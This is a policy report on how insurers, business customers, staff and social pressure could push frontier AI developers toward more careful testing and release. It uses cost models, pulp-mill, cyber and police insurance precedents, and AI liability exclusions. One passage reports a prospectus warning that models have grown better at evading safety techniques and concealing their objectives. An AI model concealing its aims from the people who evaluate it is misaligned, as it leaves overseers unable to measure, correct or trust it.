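# How insurers, customers, unions and professional norms constrain frontier AI developers

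## Which outside pressures bear on a frontier AI developer, and how they could change what it does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarise a contract or explain a chemical reaction without separate training for each task. The law constrains these companies, but so do insurers, who decide whether to cover them; customers, who decide whether to buy; staff, who can organise, refuse work or leave; and trade and professional bodies, which have their own rules. Any of these parties may withhold something the developer needs until it tests a model more thoroughly, delays its release or limits who can use it. They may also press the developer to test less, release sooner or give more people access.

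### The developers, their customers and their safety practices

*Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) lists the main competitors as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Google's models come from its DeepMind unit, and the rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI. Developers mainly sell subscriptions to chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude to individuals and offices, and charge businesses that build a model into their own software by the amount they use.

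Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes its customers in unusual detail. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rates Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it focused early on business buyers, and the accounts are consistent with that. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that usage charges brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscriptions $789 million. About 47% of sales went through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon and Google, which also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that by the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 customers were each worth at least $100,000 a year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. Many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic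 IPO*, so they could leave quickly.

Other developers are less exposed to business buyers. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Customers also cannot put pressure on a developer by withholding purchases if it sells nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that does not prioritise releasing products.

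Here, a safety practice is something a developer does to reduce harm from its models, such as testing them, monitoring for misuse, restricting access or delaying a release. Anthropic lists guardrails and "trusted access" programmes against misuse among its practices (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Such practices use staff time or computing power, require the developer to turn down sales, or give rivals weeks in which to get ahead.

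### Legal duties and things withheld

Some outside pressure comes from legal duties, which a regulator or a court can enforce. The rest comes from parties who are free to withhold money, labour, insurance cover or standing (a good name, or membership of a respected body). For example, a bank can decline to buy Claude, and an engineer can decline to work on it.

In practice, legal and non-legal pressures mix. Companies buy liability insurance because courts can order them to pay damages. If courts never did, insurers would have little to sell and no way to impose conditions. Staff can resign without help from any statute, but British law supports the union drive at Google DeepMind by letting a union win recognition (the right to bargain for a defined group of staff) even if the employer objects. Liability law can also influence customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that once businesses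 know which AI losses they will bear, they have a financial reason to prefer models that an independent auditor has examined, which gives developers a reason to seek an audit.

### Four links and a condition

An outside party's demand can change what a firm does only if there is a channel, meaning a route from that party to a decision inside the firm. A channel works only if the outsider learns of the firm's conduct, wants it changed, has leverage over the firm, and can verify the change.

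Outsiders have little ability to see how an AI developer behaves. A bank that rents a model, for example, cannot tell from the model's answers whether the developer cut the testing short. Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, what staff disclose and what comes out after an accident. Even if insurers and customers learn of a problem, they may not object. An insurer wants fewer claims on its own policies, and a customer wants a product that works and keeps its data confidential. If the harm from a model would fall on strangers, neither has a direct financial reason to object.

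An outsider's leverage is its ability to withhold something the developer needs. This varies a good deal between developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves open whether insurers, investors and business customers would create enough demand for audits of developers that sell nothing to government. Verification may be the hardest of the four. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". An outsider with less access than Anthropic is unlikely to measure this better.

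A simple condition ties these links to the firm's decision. It adapts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A firm that cares only about money changes a practice when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the outsider detects the practice, L is the loss the outsider can then impose, and C is the cost of the change, including business lost to rivals.

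In a hypothetical case, a group of banks tells a developer that it will cancel its contracts if it finds the developer releasing models without an outside test. The contracts earn the developer $200 million a year in profit. Testing would cost $20 million a year, and the delay would lose the developer another $30 million in profit to rivals, for a total of $50 million. If the banks have a 15% chance of finding out, the expected loss from not testing is 0.15 × $200 million, or $30 million, so the developer keeps releasing models without the test. It would break even at a 25% chance. If the banks win the right to inspect test reports and the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss becomes $60 million, and testing is cheaper. The developer would also agree to test at the original 15% if all its rivals adopted the same test, because it would no longer lose $30 million to them and the remaining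 $20 million cost is less than the expected loss.

Verification also gives developers a reason to change. If the banks cannot tell a developer that has changed from one that has only promised to, they will punish both or neither, so the honest developer will be treated no better for changing.

The cost of responsible development deserves the most attention in this industry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of responsible development, and recommends that laboratories coordinate on safety research. Anthropic's prospectus is a small example. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a promise to admit embedded outside evaluators whatever other developers do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. A developer would lose little business by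 admitting evaluators but could lose a great deal by slowing down alone.

The threat of damages deters only a company with assets to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay ordinary judgments. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

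The condition is a rough guide. Managers act on their own guesses about p and L, which may be far off, and some change a practice because they think it is wrong.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic forms of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People can leave an organisation that is getting worse (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A customer who cancels or an engineer who resigns is using exit. Petitions, negotiations over contract terms and union bargaining claims are forms of voice.

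When people leave (exit), the firm suffers at once, but its managers learn little about why, since a fall in sales may come from the price, the product or a rival's advertising. When people complain (voice), managers learn exactly what to change, but they can ignore the complaints unless people might also leave. Exit and voice can also weaken each other. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its most useful critics. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may draw public attention but can no longer object inside the company. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, holds people back from leaving and so gives voice more time to work.

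Hirschman also described how competition can weaken the pressure that departing customers put on a firm. If every firm in a market has the same fault, dissatisfied customers may simply change places, and each firm gains from the others roughly what it loses. A business that leaves one AI developer over thin testing and joins another with equally thin testing has changed nothing. Rapid growth also weakens the pressure. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier, even after counting those who cut back or left. A company growing at that rate can lose a large account with little effect.

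### The social licence

Communities and campaigners often have no contract to cancel or job to leave. To explain how they still influence firms, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton argued in *Social License and Environment Protection* (2002) that a company operates under three "licences": a legal one from regulators, an economic one from customers, investors and lenders, and a social one, meaning how far local people and wider society accept what it does. (*Law & Social Inquiry* published the work in 2004 as *Social License and Environmental Protection*.)

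The researchers studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that made bleached paper pulp with the same technology, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. They chose pulp partly because the industry's profits were thin and its customers seldom paid extra for a greener product, which made it a hard test. Even so, the mills discharged on average only 37% of the water pollutants their permits allowed.

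The clearest example of local pressure is a mill that spent $13 million on an odour-control system that no law required. Its managers said they did it to pacify the neighbours, who had been making 300 to 350 complaints a year. A comparison of two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies, also suggests that local pressure matters. The mill with the exemplary record stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The mill with the weaker record was the main employer in a remote company town, though it seems to have had more financial backing.

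The licences often strengthened one another. New Zealand law gave residents a right to challenge a mill's permit, and one mill faced 169 submissions in 1994–95. Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and the two mills in the sample with the lowest chlorinated discharges both faced pressure from European buyers. But the economic licence more often held mills back. The paper company Champion invested $330 million in a North Carolina mill and cut its chlorinated discharges far below what the government eventually required. Pulp prices fell, the mill had higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian firm invested early in chlorine-free pulp, found that buyers would not pay a premium for it, and replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues concluded that investors would tolerate very costly measures only when regulation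 forced competitors to spend as much, so the rivals' share of C mattered in this industry too.

Social pressure also failed when people could not detect a harm, agree on a demand or find some leverage. One Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank because it judged that the local group could do it no real damage. People campaigned against dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, only after chemists could measure traces of it and the public already feared it. Most AI hazards resemble dioxin in that outsiders need instruments to detect them and a reason to care about the results.

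It is uncertain how widely this finding applies. In a companion paper on the same mills, *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham credited stricter regulation and growing political pressure with large improvements over 30 years, so the social licence was not the only cause. In *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan found that most reputation-sensitive chemical firms went well beyond what the law required, while fear of penalties mattered more to small and medium-sized firms. The same researchers titled their 2009 paper on trucking, an industry of many small operators, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*. Frontier developers are few, large and closely watched, which makes them more like the reputation-sensitive chemical firms.

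### Evidence of influence

Showing that outside pressure changed a developer's practice requires a dated demand, a later change in the practice, and no better explanation for the change. Few cases meet all three conditions, even in the pulp study. At one company, executives traced their concern for the environment to the day Greenpeace activists hung a banner from the head office. One measure of the company's water pollution fell by a third between late 1990 and early 1994, then fell again by almost half. But a new permit was due in 1995, and Gunningham and colleagues accept that the company was partly anticipating stricter rules. The odour system is a better case because no law required it, but the evidence for the motive is the managers' own account.

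Anthropic's delay of a training run would not meet this standard. The delay was a safety practice, and the stated reason was security, but without an earlier demand from an insurer, a customer or the staff, it is not evidence of outside pressure. Anthropic's warning to investors is also weak evidence. Nolan reports that the company told them its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections. This shows that Anthropic had thought about the risk, but companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The standard will also miss some real influence, because when a firm gives way before anyone asks, there is no dated demand to find.

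The same condition for change applies when pressure weakens a safeguard, and it may be easier to meet. A customer notices at once when a safeguard blocks its work, so p is close to one, but it may never notice a safeguard that protects somebody else. For example, stored prompts can help a developer find misuse, but a business with secrets would rather the developer stored nothing. Anthropic has reversed itself on data retention. Governments can also push developers to weaken safeguards. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to open its models to every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late October Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

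## How liability insurance can make a company more careful, and when it fails to

Liability insurance pays a company's legal costs and damages when someone sues it. Because the insurer will pay for the company's mistakes, the insurer has a reason to want the company to be careful, but the company has less reason to be. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. It worried people long before economists modelled it. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* cites the legal scholar André Tunc's view that people in the early nineteenth century would have thought liability insurance immoral, and notes that the Soviet Union banned it.

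### The insurer's tools

An insurer's influence begins before it sells a policy. An applicant fills in a form about its business and precautions, and the insurer may check the answers, for example by surveying a site before it covers pollution. The insurer can also refuse cover, which amounts to a ban if the business cannot operate without it.

An insurer that accepts an applicant then sets a price. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, describes how insurers use that price to influence conduct. A premium that varies with risk works like a tax on danger, because the policyholder pays more for each risk it keeps. For example, American car insurers often took 20% off the premium for owners who fitted LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Insurers also raise or lower the premium over time according to the policyholder's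 claims, a practice called experience rating.

An insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover instead of offering a discount for it. Property insurers sometimes demand more fire protection than the local building code does. Some insurers also inspect and advise. For example, pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built, and product liability insurers review designs and warning labels. Insurers have also paid for research together, including crash tests of new cars.

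A policy can leave part of a loss with the policyholder. The policyholder pays the first part, called the deductible, and anything above the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. It also bears any kind of loss that the policy excludes. Shavell gives an example of why partial cover helps. A firm has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7%. If its insurer covers the whole loss and cannot see whether the firm took the precaution, the firm has no reason to spend the $1,000. If the policy covers only $60,000, the firm bears the other $40,000. The precaution then reduces the firm's expected loss by 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs.

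The insurer's last opportunity to influence how careful a policyholder is comes after an accident, when it investigates the claim and usually runs the legal defence. It can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke a condition or gave false answers on the application. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that checking only the applications that lead to claims is much cheaper than checking them all, and the threat of losing cover encourages applicants to tell the truth. That threat also gives policyholders a reason to hide awkward evidence from their insurer.

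### Whether insurers can do the work of regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer sees claims from many policyholders, so it may know better than any one of them which precautions are worth the money. Competition gives it a reason to use that knowledge, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite some direct evidence from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, that basing a firm's premiums on its past claims (experience rating) has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

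According to the LPE Project's summary of *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz question the evidence that insurance makes companies more careful, and doubt that insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose a firm would have 10 accidents a year without insurance, 14 with insurance but no monitoring, and 11 with both. The monitoring prevents three accidents, but the firm still has one more than it would without insurance. An example of an insurer demanding a precaution shows only that monitoring had some effect. To show that insurance made the firm safer, a researcher has to compare the firm with a similar uninsured one.

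The two sides also disagree about the effects of competition. Critics point to insurers that charged too little in order to gain market share, and to others that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Thorough inspection costs money and annoys clients, who can move to an insurer with a shorter form. Whether an insurer knows more than a policyholder about reducing risk depends on the policyholder. A homeowner probably knows less than an insurer about storm-proofing a roof, but an AI developer knows far more about its models than any insurer does.

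In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurers can do little to improve safety where customers already punish a firm for unsafe products. He thinks they could help most in preventing catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because the market gives firms little reason to prevent these and managers tend to underestimate them. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

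### A $20 million safeguard

How much more careful insurance makes a developer depends heavily on the policy limit. For example, a developer might have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year might cut that chance to 0.2%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm from $50 million a year to $20 million, a saving of $30 million, which is more than it costs.

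Now suppose the developer has a policy with a $50 million limit. The insurer will never pay more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments only from $250,000 a year to $100,000. Even if it passed on the whole $150,000 as a discount, that would cover less than 1% of the cost of the safeguard. The limit would have to be about $6.7 billion before the insurer saved $20 million. (The safeguard might also prevent smaller losses, which would give the insurer more reason to pay for it.)

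The developer's behavior also depends on its wealth. The table ignores the insurer's costs and profit. It assumes that the developer cares only about its average yearly cost and must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

| Developer's assets | Cover | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | None | $30 million | Yes |
| Over $10 billion | $50 million, with a discount for the safeguard | $30 million | Yes |
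| Over $10 billion | $10 billion, no discount | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion | None | $6 million | No |
| $2 billion | $50 million, with a discount | $6.15 million | No |
| $2 billion | $10 billion, no discount | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion | $10 billion, with a discount | $30 million | Yes |

The rich developer would buy the safeguard without insurance, because it would bear the whole loss itself. A $50 million policy hardly changes this. But if the insurer could not see the safeguard and the policy's limit exceeded about $3.3 billion, the developer would do better without the safeguard, because it would count only the part of the loss above the limit. A low limit therefore creates little moral hazard, but it also gives the insurer little reason to demand precautions. Even a rich developer may neglect the safeguard if its managers think the 0.5% is really zero. Trout lists young companies'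 founders' overconfidence as one of the faults that an insurer could correct.

The developer with $2 billion cannot lose more than $2 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 0.3% of that, or $6 million. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm ignores the part of the damages it could never pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such firms also have less reason to insure. Without the safeguard, full cover would cost the developer $50 million a year, 80% of it for damages the developer could never have paid itself.

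For ordinary lawsuits, the largest AI developers are more like the rich firm. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and was reportedly using some of its own funds. In a catastrophe, even these developers would be like the poorer firm. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care if the possible harm were even larger. The essay proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, as a remedy.

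A government could instead make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and less careful if they cannot. In the last two rows of the table, compulsory full cover raises the poorer developer's saving from $6 million to $30 million if there is a discount for the safeguard, and cuts it to zero if there is not. Compulsory cover may also lead a developer to do less of the risky work, because it must pay $50 million a year for its risks.

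The incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts counted the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would eliminate the developer's 0.5% chance of having to pay, making it worth $20 million to a developer with $4 billion. Under the stricter rule in the table, a developer would need about $6.7 billion for the safeguard to be worth that much.

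All these figures also assume that victims can prove their case. If they could do so only half the time, the safeguard would save even the rich developer just $15 million, and the developer would not buy it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned California that insurance is unlikely to make companies pay for the harm they cause unless they are legally liable for it.

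### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer break-ins, is the nearest precedent for insuring AI. The market grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Many of those people sued. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, estimated in 2015 that the average legal cost of a breach was $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had spread sprinklers.

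Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers largely failed to make companies more careful, and that insurers will fail with AI for similar reasons. (Schwarcz is also one of the two critics in the earlier debate.) Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, which could not show how well a company had set up its defences. For example, a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security seldom paid less for cover.

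Neither insurers nor their clients much wanted closer inspection. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Joerg Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance firm, gives another reason in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership). An insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it may face a claim itself, so it may prefer not to look.

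Insurers also had trouble learning from cyberattacks. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because lawyers for people suing over the attack might obtain the records. Insurers' claims data therefore did not always show which safeguards worked. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many clients.

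Other writers give insurers more credit. Tech Policy Press links insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks to the spread of multi-factor authentication. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on an OECD website, describes cyber insurance as a major reason for better security at many businesses. Proeve says that the ransomware losses forced insurers to start checking what applicants told them. These accounts are compatible with much of what Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require basic controls, but doubt that insurers know which controls work best or can check that clients use them properly.

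Neither side compares break-ins at insured companies with break-ins at similar uninsured companies. The history is more useful for explaining why insurers had trouble judging security than for measuring how much they improved or weakened their clients' security.

### Police liability insurance

Evidence from American policing is more encouraging. Insurers cover most US police agencies, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance*. The policies often cover punitive damages and deliberate acts such as assault, so the risk of moral hazard is high.

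The law professor John Rappaport studied how insurers deal with this in a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* article. An earlier version drew on 29 interviews with people involved in police insurance, according to Carrier Management (2016). Jotwell put the number at more than thirty, including insurers, lawyers, police chiefs and consultants.

Rappaport's own summary, *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), gives examples of almost every tool. Insurers helped write police policies, including a guide to lawful strip searches from one insurer, and subsidised simulators for use-of-force training. They inspected records and rode along with patrols. One insurer sent people to listen to gossip in bars where officers drank. Some police departments dismissed officers, and even chiefs, after insurers demanded it. In extreme cases, towns closed their police forces after losing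 their insurance.

Insurers put less pressure on police forces where inspection cost too much or claims were rare. Small towns paid too little in premiums to make individual monitoring worthwhile, and the largest cities usually paid claims themselves instead of buying insurance. Insurers also struggled with wrongful convictions, which can be very expensive but are uncommon and often lead to claims only years later. Some insurers seemed to ignore the risk, while others overreacted to the last large loss. As far as Rappaport could tell, they did not charge more to police forces that failed to record interrogations on video, even though recording helps prevent false confessions.

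The interviews show that insurers can change what an organisation does, but not that insured police forces treat people better than similar forces without insurance. Rappaport left that question for later research. He also warned that insurers who manage the risk badly could make policing worse, according to *Private insurance companies can play a powerful role in reforming police practices* (Brancaccio, Shin and Schroeder, 2020).

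### How frontier AI compares

Insurers are most likely to make a company safer when they have data on past losses, know which safeguards work, and can inspect the company, and when losses do not all happen at once. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions for ordinary accidents, but hardly any for catastrophes.

Insurers are getting more data on some losses. Schwarcz and Wolff think that insurers could build reasonable models of self-driving car crashes, because these are visible and frequent. Lawsuits over copyright and harmful chatbot conversations are also giving insurers some idea of the sums involved. Other losses leave less evidence. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Catastrophes are even harder to model. If ten developers each had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss, one would occur about once in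 20 years. Insurers could not tell from claims records whether a safeguard had cut that chance to 0.2%, especially as developers replace their models much more often than every 20 years.

Losses from AI are also likely to be correlated, meaning that many policyholders could make claims at once. Thousands of companies use models from the same few developers, so a fault in one model could affect many of them. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem because so many businesses use Windows or Amazon's cloud services. Many excluded some of the largest risks and strictly limited how much cover they sold. AI insurers already use limits and exclusions. Because these reduce what an insurer would pay after a catastrophe, any discount for a safeguard against one is less likely to cover the safeguard's cost.

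More is known about which safeguards work for ordinary security than about which make the models themselves safe. A 2025 IBM study, cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, found that 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems, but this is weak evidence that such controls prevent breaches without the same figure for companies that had no breach. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make models safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. A June 2026 report by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by Proeve, concluded that current AI evaluations "are not fit for" setting the terms of insurance. The same model can score differently depending on who tests it and how, and losses happen in use, where conditions differ from the test.

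Frontier AI has a clear advantage on one condition, inspection. There are only a few developers, and each one's policy could be large enough to pay for close inspection, which insurers could not afford for small towns. But most insurers lack the technical staff, and developers may not want to hand over evidence that an insurer could use to refuse a claim.

Trout proposes a law that would address several of these problems. It would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement through a company it owns and uses only to insure itself. The members of a mutual would share one another's losses, which would give them a reason to check one another's safeguards, as American nuclear operators do through a peer-review body. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather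 have governments require incident reports, audits and tests than wait for insurers to work out what to demand. The choice between these approaches partly depends on whether a specialised insurer could learn to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it could not, large compulsory policies would leave developers with less reason to be careful than they have now.

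## What insurance frontier AI developers can buy, and on what terms

Frontier AI developers cannot buy enough liability insurance to cover the largest claims they might face. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI-risk insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest developers are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Developers have to rely on ordinary corporate insurance, some small specialist policies and their own money.

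### The developers' own cover

AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, according to brokers quoted by Hindustan Times. These include cyber insurance and general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or causes certain other harms, such as defaming a competitor. The companies have grown so fast that claims could exceed the limits on these policies.

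The best-known figure for a developer's AI cover comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Dey (2025). All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

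OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks since the 2010s. A captive creates little moral hazard, because the developer still loses its own money when something goes wrong. But no outsider inspects the developer or sets conditions unless the captive passes some of the risk to another insurer.

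In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its insurance had not covered all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini* reports. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause harm that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

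Kevin Kalinich, who heads Aon's work on cyber risk, said in 2025 that the insurance industry did not have enough capacity for the companies that provide AI models. Capacity is the amount of money insurers are prepared to risk on one kind of loss. According to CSIS, large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for their buildings, while the visible limit for frontier developers is in the low hundreds of millions.

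A small policy can still be useful to a developer. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure investors and regulators, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, one-thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

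### Why insurers fear correlated losses

According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. The difference comes from how insurers use their capital.

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will very rarely be more than 130, so $30 million of extra capital will cover the excess in almost any year.

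Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they make claims only when it fails. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but if the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion, so it needs another $9.9 billion of capital. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that money, the insurer must charge each business about $89,000, compared with about $10,000 when the claims are independent. Few businesses would pay $89,000 for $1 million of cover.

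In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that customers would not pay a premium that reflected the worst case for failures in widely used models. They explain that these failures are harder to insure against than hurricanes, which insurers can name and measure, and for which they have long records of damage. A fault in a model has no comparable scale and might reach every business that uses the model on the same day.

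A single failure by a developer could cause losses for thousands of its customers, and this affects what insurance the developer can buy. An insurer that covered both the developer and those customers could have to pay all of them. A $50 million limit on the developer's policy would cap only what the insurer pays on the developer's own claim.

Besides the risk of correlated losses, insurers cannot easily see how a client uses AI, and they have little idea what a typical claim would cost. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost after its chatbot invented a discount with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Kenneth Abraham, one of the sceptics about regulation by insurance, argued with fellow law professor Catherine Sharkey in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS, they pointed out that insurers were already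 paying some AI claims under existing policies, and predicted that a dedicated market would grow as cyber insurance did. Their argument fits ordinary claims better than a failure that affects thousands of businesses at once, which insurers have not yet faced.

### What the new exclusions remove

Many business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may pay for losses involving AI. Lawyers call this silent AI cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending payments) was silent. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that most of this silent exposure was in cyber, general liability, directors' and officers', and technology errors and omissions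 policies, the last of which cover faulty technical work. AIUC sells AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Insurers are now asking for the right to remove this cover. Most American insurers of businesses use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies:

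| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the cover for a firm's products and completed work |

For example, suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad instructions for installing a heater, and the customer's house burns down. A policy with CG 40 48 could still pay, but one with CG 40 47 probably would not. If the chatbot falsely called a rival a fraud, neither policy would be likely to pay.

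By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Far fewer insurers were involved, because insurers file their wording state by state, often through several subsidiaries. CSIS counts just over 60 insurance groups that had asked to exclude AI, which would be roughly 40 filings per group. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, but an insurer with approval may never use the exclusion. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, aicentral reports. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited, and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions that an insurer could apply to an AI claim.

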